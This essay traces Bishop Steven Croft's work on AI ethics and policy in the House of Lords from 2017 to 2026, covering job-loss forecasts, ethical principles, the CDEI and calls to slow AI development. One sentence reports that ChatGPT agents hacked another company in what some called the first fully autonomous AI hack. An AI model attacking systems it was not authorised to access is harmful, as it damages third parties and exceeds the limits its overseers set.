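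David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, admitted that they had "slightly emphasised the critical part". For the creative side, he suggested that primary school children build neural networks out of toilet rolls. The historian David Edgerton thought society should decide collectively what kinds of machines it wanted, as he believed Britain had partly done after 1945. He also warned that discussing things ethically could be "a way of not talking about them economically and politically". The warning was fair, because the committee was about to propose a national ethical code that left out inequality.

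Edgerton was equally sceptical about jobs. He thought it would be a disservice to tell parents that AI would largely determine their children's prospects, when Brexit would probably matter more. The computer scientist Peter McOwan recalled the constituency figures as a percentage of jobs "to be lost", though Buston had said only that those jobs were at high risk. McOwan still did not expect the outcome to be that bad.

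### The end of the life script

Croft wrote about economics himself a month later, in *Tough questions for technology*, his January article for the Church Times (Croft, 2018). He said that the "traditional life script" of two decades of education, four of work and then retirement might soon stop being the norm. Moore had made a similar point in November, saying that people would return to training several times and that the boundary between learner and worker would become porous. Croft also repeated the fear behind Q98, that the effects would be greatest in the poorest communities, which were still adjusting to the loss of jobs in mining and manufacturing.

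He was less careful with the numbers. He wrote that, on some estimates, 20 to 40 per cent of jobs "in the economy" were at high risk by the early 2030s. He thus presented Buston's range across constituencies, from the safest to the most exposed, as uncertainty about the country as a whole, although the gap between places was what had first alarmed him. The statement is not false, because the national figure must fall within that range if Buston was right about every constituency.

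In 2026 it is too early to judge the forecast, because the early 2030s have not arrived and "at high risk" was not a count of jobs that would disappear. In 2019 the Office for National Statistics put only about 7 per cent of jobs in England at high risk, far below the 2017 range, so that range probably depended largely on the method used.

Croft's remedy went further than anything he had put to the witnesses on work. He wrote that AI needed "a deeper and better vision" of economics and politics than free-market capitalism, and that society would need "radical new ways of structuring support", such as universal basic income or universal basic services, in which the state gives everyone free access to essentials such as housing, transport and the internet. Croft may have found the idea of universal basic services in a proposal that Moore's institute published in October 2017.

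This argument is thin. Croft gave no costs and did not choose between the two policies, although they compete for the same money. He also did not answer the witnesses' objections. Basic income does not give people the purpose that Buston thought they got from work, and Susskind had told Croft that it would barely affect the concentration of wealth.

### What are humans good for?

Buston's remark about purpose raises a question of human dignity, whether people keep their worth when nobody needs their labour. Croft wrote about what it means to be human, but did not use the word "dignity" in his August 2017 post, the January article or his November 2018 address to his diocesan synod. He connected being human with work from the start. In the August post, he raised the subject under the heading of self-driving lorries and the future of work, where he quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly's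 prediction that people would spend decades "continually asking what humans are good for".

Croft's theology rejects the assumption in Kelly's question that humans have to be good for something. He told the synod, in an address that the Diocese of Oxford published, that human identity rests in understanding that "we are made and loved by God" and called into relationship with God and one another. On this view, a lorry driver who loses his job to software is worth no less as a person. Croft did not spell out that step, but it would have given basic income a better moral foundation than he offered in January, because there is less reason to make a decent living depend on a job if a person's worth does not.

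He still thought work was important. The January article described the power to create as a key part of being human, and the sixth of his ten principles was that AI should mainly enhance human labour and creativity, not replace them. But he told the synod that one benefit of AI would be to eliminate "dull and unsatisfying" jobs. He seems to have valued work as a way for people to use their gifts, so losing good work would harm them even if their worth did not depend on it.

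This is hard to reconcile with Croft's earlier statement, at Q98, that nobody could avoid the productivity gains that would drive the disruption. If employers have no choice, they will replace workers whenever it is profitable, regardless of any ethical code about enhancing human labour. The sixth principle makes sense only if a society can decide to give up some of those gains, and Croft did not say in January who would make that decision or who would bear the cost.

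## How Croft described the committee's work afterwards

Croft first described the inquiry on his blog on 16 April 2018, the day the report came out. He wrote that he had at first expected the serious dangers of AI to come a generation later, as in science fiction, and had lost sleep over books and talks about conscious machines. As he heard more evidence, he instead lost sleep worrying that the wrong people could already use personal data to manipulate political opinion, that computers might make important decisions about people's lives, and that inequality might widen.

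This account is slightly too simple, because the evidence probably strengthened a change of mind that had already begun. In July 2017, before the committee had heard any witnesses, Croft listed four subjects for the Church Times, and superintelligence was not one of them. A synod address of June 2025, published by the Diocese of Oxford, dates the start of his interest in AI to about 2016, so the science fiction may belong mostly to the year before he joined the committee.

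In the blog, Croft noted that chatbots were already offering cognitive behavioural therapy, some of them for money, and asked what would stop them exploiting vulnerable people once they could imitate humans convincingly. He thought the first developers were "mainly very ethical" and wanted regulation for the generation after them. He was still raising the issue in March 2026, when he supported amendments to regulate chatbots, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about UK Steel Industry* (2026) records.

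Croft also argued in the blog that Britain and Europe should lead on ethics. He wrote that Silicon Valley wanted as little regulation as possible and that China took a very different view of personal data. That left Europe, and above all the United Kingdom, to take the lead. He credited Europe with a firm grounding in Christian values and individual rights. He told the news website Politico that the matter was urgent because the use of AI had outstripped public awareness of what it could do, and Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018) repeated this.

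Croft argues by elimination but considers only three candidates. Christian values do not distinguish Europe from the United States, where more people go to church. His point about individual rights was stronger, since the European Union's new data protection law took effect the following month. The EU adopted a general AI law in 2024, but Britain, which Croft had expected to lead, still had no AI bill in May 2026.

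### The debate of 19 November 2018

The Lords debated the report seven months after it came out. In his speech, which appears in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate* (2018), Croft again described losing sleep over AI. At first he had worried about "conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence", but he judged that "we are probably more than a generation away from those risks". Once the inquiry was under way, present-day AI kept him awake instead. His image of AI had changed from the Terminator robot to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collects data for others to sell and reuse.

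Killer robots did not belong on that list, given Croft's earlier statements. In April he had called autonomous weapons "a present reality", and he had said much the same to his synod three days before the debate.

On jobs, he spoke about South Yorkshire, as he had in Q98. The new industries in the old coalfield of the Dearne Valley were warehousing and call centres, and he expected "immense disruption" there in the next decade. The wording is blunter in the version the Diocese of Oxford published, which is probably his prepared text: "a massive proportion of those jobs will go".

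He also told the House that experts from every sector had been "unmistakably clear" about the need for a stronger ethical strand in British AI. Most witnesses wanted people to take ethics seriously but disagreed about what that required. Michael Wooldridge doubted that AI needed ethical guidelines of its own, and Dame Fiona Caldicott thought the NHS arguably had too many ethics bodies already.

Croft asked the government to affirm the five principles that afternoon. He wanted a much stronger role for government and civil society, "not necessarily to regulate" but to set benchmarks, encourage good practice and give citizens and consumers more of a say. He also called for vigorous public debate about what it means to be human and to live well with technology. The government could have agreed to nearly all of this without passing a law. At the report's launch, the Cambridge researcher Stephen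 Cave had criticised the technology industry's old motto, "move fast and break things". Croft ended by asking whether the government's motto was still "move fast and mend things".

### How the AGI forecast has fared

A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so Croft's forecast put AGI in the mid-2040s or later. By late 2026 that looked much too late. AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, Mbah's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* reported that ChatGPT agents had hacked another company, in what some called the first fully autonomous AI hack. AGI had not yet arrived, because AI systems still failed at much of the paid work that human professionals do.

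Croft kept to the forecast for years. In mid-2023, when ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users, he told his synod that autonomous general AI was "probably decades away". He added that talk of Terminators could distract people from nearer dangers, such as the police using facial recognition without proper governance. That November he told the Lords that climate change and AI were both areas of "existential risk in this and future decades" (Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2023)). He did not explain how he reconciled the two statements, and in his 2026 speeches he neither repeated the forecast nor withdrew it.

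### From committee member to government adviser

The day after the 2018 debate, the government announced that Croft would join the founding board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). He served three years. In the Lords on 12 February 2020, he declared his board membership as an interest and called himself "a graduate of the AI Select Committee", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020).

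Lord Clement-Jones had called that debate, which was about public bodies' use of algorithms to make decisions and predictions. Croft said there was little information about where public bodies used them, and that parts of the public sector felt like "the wild west". Police officers, social workers and recruiters each have their own professional codes, so he wanted shared principles to keep the rules consistent. He thought the field was too wide for a single regulator but too dangerous to leave unregulated.

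He credited the select committee with this approach, but the principles he now recommended were the OECD's. The CDEI had informally adopted them and used them in its advice on online targeting, and he wanted them to become "our reference point in every piece of work". The switch was sensible because the government had signed up to the OECD principles the previous May, so ministers could hardly reject them. Their rules on safety and accountability are also more relevant to a council using an algorithm in social care than a ban on machines with the power to destroy. Baroness Barran, the minister, replied that the government was updating its own data ethics framework.

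### Questioning witnesses again

On 14 October 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee tried out a new procedure for checking what had become of an earlier committee's recommendations, starting with the AI committee's. Croft and four other former members of that committee, including Clement-Jones, questioned nine witnesses in three sessions in one morning.

By now Croft was much less of an outsider. One witness, Roger Taylor, chaired the CDEI, and Croft sat on its board. Another, Carly Kind, directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI chaired by Dame Wendy Hall, and Croft was working on one of the institute's projects. He declared both interests.

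In Q3 of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence follow-up transcript, Croft asked what the greatest barriers to ethical AI were. Hall said she had shared his "10 commandments" with many people and called them "a very good list". She then said that "AI will be used for good" was a fabulous statement but "quite meaningless in terms of what will happen". The first item on both Croft's list and the committee's says almost exactly the same thing as that statement. Hall wanted simple ways for companies to audit their algorithms and data for bias.

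Wooldridge had moved towards Croft's position. He now said that the many codes of conduct published since 2017 had "hugely informed the debate", and that his students were demanding ethics. He worried most about complacency. Durham had a system for judging whether the police should keep people in custody overnight, and he feared that officers would start to rely on such a system once it seemed to make the right decisions. The economist Daniel Susskind, whose father Richard had answered Q98, pointed out that companies do not necessarily hire computer scientists "for the sensitivity of their moral reasoning", and he wanted practical guidance for them.

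In Q10 Croft asked whether Britain had the right balance between individual privacy and the public good, and whether Covid was shifting it. Kind called this "a false dichotomy". In the institute's research, people were happy for their data to be used against the pandemic, provided their rights were protected. She thought privacy and the public good were compatible and that private gain conflicted with both, and she complained that a few companies, mostly American, held most of the data. Taylor agreed in part but insisted that "it is impossible to reduce this trade-off to zero" (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence). He was right about that, because some useful research needs personal details that people would rather keep private. But Kind's view is much closer to what Croft was saying by 2026.

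He was more direct with the ministers. In Q16 he complained that the slow progress of the Online Harms Bill was beginning to damage confidence in the government's commitment to ethics. Caroline Dinenage blamed Covid for some of the delay and said she hoped to have the legislation ready early the next year. Croft replied, "That is hugely encouraging" (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence). The resulting Online Safety Act did not become law until October 2023.

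Lord McFall, the chair, said the former members would draft the follow-up report, so Croft probably contributed to it. The report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) says it urged the government to stop deciding what the ethics were and work out how to build them into AI systems. Hall, Susskind and Kind had all argued for that change.

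### A scorecard in 2022

The Lords did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022. In his speech, published in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022), Croft took the report's title as his theme. He structured the speech around the five principles of 2018, almost as a point-by-point assessment, though he admitted the principles were "not perfect, in hindsight".

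He thought the common good needed restating, because the benefits of AI would not reach everyone without national and international regulation. "Government, not big tech, must lead", he said. He said intelligibility and fairness were easier to talk about than to practise, and that the country still lacked a strong body to co-ordinate the work, an implicit criticism of the CDEI, which he had just left. On privacy, he welcomed the Online Safety Bill but said society was still careless with its data. He judged the government weakest on education, because parents needed help with children growing up online and workers needed to know their rights.

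He called autonomous weapons "a major piece of unfinished business in both reports" and asked for a United Nations treaty to limit them. In November 2018 he had said killer robots were more than a generation away, but he now wanted Parliament to act urgently. His prepared text also asked the Lords for a new select committee on the subject, though the official record of his speech does not include that request. The House appointed one in January 2023.

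### Ethics before risk

By July 2023 ministers were talking mostly about risk and regulation. Croft objected that these "must both rest on the foundation of ethics" (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023)). He cited Pope John Paul II's 1979 argument that technology needs a matching development in morals, which always seems to lag behind. He said engineers alone could not supply this moral development, so society had to discuss whether AI would bring more equality and dignity or "human enslavement to algorithms".

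The point is sound, because nobody can assess a risk without first deciding what counts as harm, and people disagree about whether, for example, a duller job is a harm. But the government already had five principles of its own by then, including fairness. Croft's main complaint was about who had taken part in the discussion. He repeated it after the government's AI summit that November, where he saw no evidence that civil society was present.

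He was also disappointed in the CDEI. He told the House that it "began well" but never had an independent legal footing and had become less and less central to the government's thinking. Matt Hancock had told the committee in 2017 that the centre would not be a regulator, and Croft had not objected then. Viscount Camrose, the minister, replied that the government was still working with the centre. The government disbanded the centre's advisory board that September and renamed the centre a few months later.

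### Asking for brakes

Croft was much harsher in his 2026 speeches. On 19 May he told the Lords there was "a massive hole in the centre of government policy" on online safety and relations with technology companies. He said a few global companies, which had to satisfy their shareholders, were not serving citizens' interests. He asked, "Where are the laws binding development on superintelligent AI?" (Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026)).

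Baroness Smith, replying for the government, said that existing expert regulators already covered most AI systems at the point of use. The committee had recommended much the same arrangement in 2018. Croft was now asking for something his committee had called inappropriate at that stage, though he did not mention this. The change was reasonable, because a regulator for hospitals or banks can check how they use an AI system but has no say over whether a company builds a superintelligent one.

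In April 2018 Croft wrote that AI was too important to leave to multinationals working for their shareholders, but this was one of many concerns he listed. On 5 June 2026, in a debate that the Archbishop of Canterbury had called, he described development for profit as "the primary risk of AI in the present moment" (Church in Parliament). He said people were being reduced to consumers or to "units of production, serving the algorithm".

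Croft's view of work had changed too. In November 2018 he called education "the only antidote we discovered" to the disruption of jobs. By July 2024 he was arguing that work was "fundamental to human flourishing" and that new employment laws should consider autonomy and creativity as well as pay (Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2024)). In May 2025 his diocese invited about 100 teenagers to its clergy conference, and their most common worry was what AI would do to their careers. More education is little help to a well-qualified school leaver if employers stop hiring beginners, so in June 2026 Croft asked for more investment in entry-level jobs, a more human application process and new public institutions comparable to the BBC.

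Lord Markham replied that technology had always created jobs nobody could foresee, such as personal training, much as Viscount Ridley had argued in 2017. Croft said that warehouses, call centres and coding were seeing "vast reductions" in staff, but he gave no figures for how many jobs had gone or how many of those losses AI had caused.

Croft made his last speech in the House on Thursday 23 July 2026, in a debate on technology and national sovereignty. Lords Whips (2026) list him as a speaker in that debate, though the Diocese of Oxford's *Diocese gathers for Bishop Steven's farewell service* dates the speech to Friday 24 July. He thanked his colleagues on the AI committee, among others, for teaching him so much. His main question was "where are the brakes on AI development globally?" He said the speed of change was "not inevitable but is almost entirely driven by commercial factors", according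 to the transcript in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*.

In Q98 he had said that nobody could avoid the competitive gains that would drive the disruption, but he now thought states could slow it down, first by asserting their sovereignty and then by acting together. He had wanted government "not necessarily to regulate" in 2018, but in 2026 he asked ministers about their "willingness to slow development to a manageable pace".

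Croft still thought public debate lagged behind the technology, expected Britain to bring other countries together, and looked to the Christian tradition for guiding values. As in 2018, he did not say who would lose out if some of the gains from AI were given up. A country that slows down alone may lose business to others, which is presumably why he wanted a coalition, but he did not say what the coalition should do about a country that refused to join.
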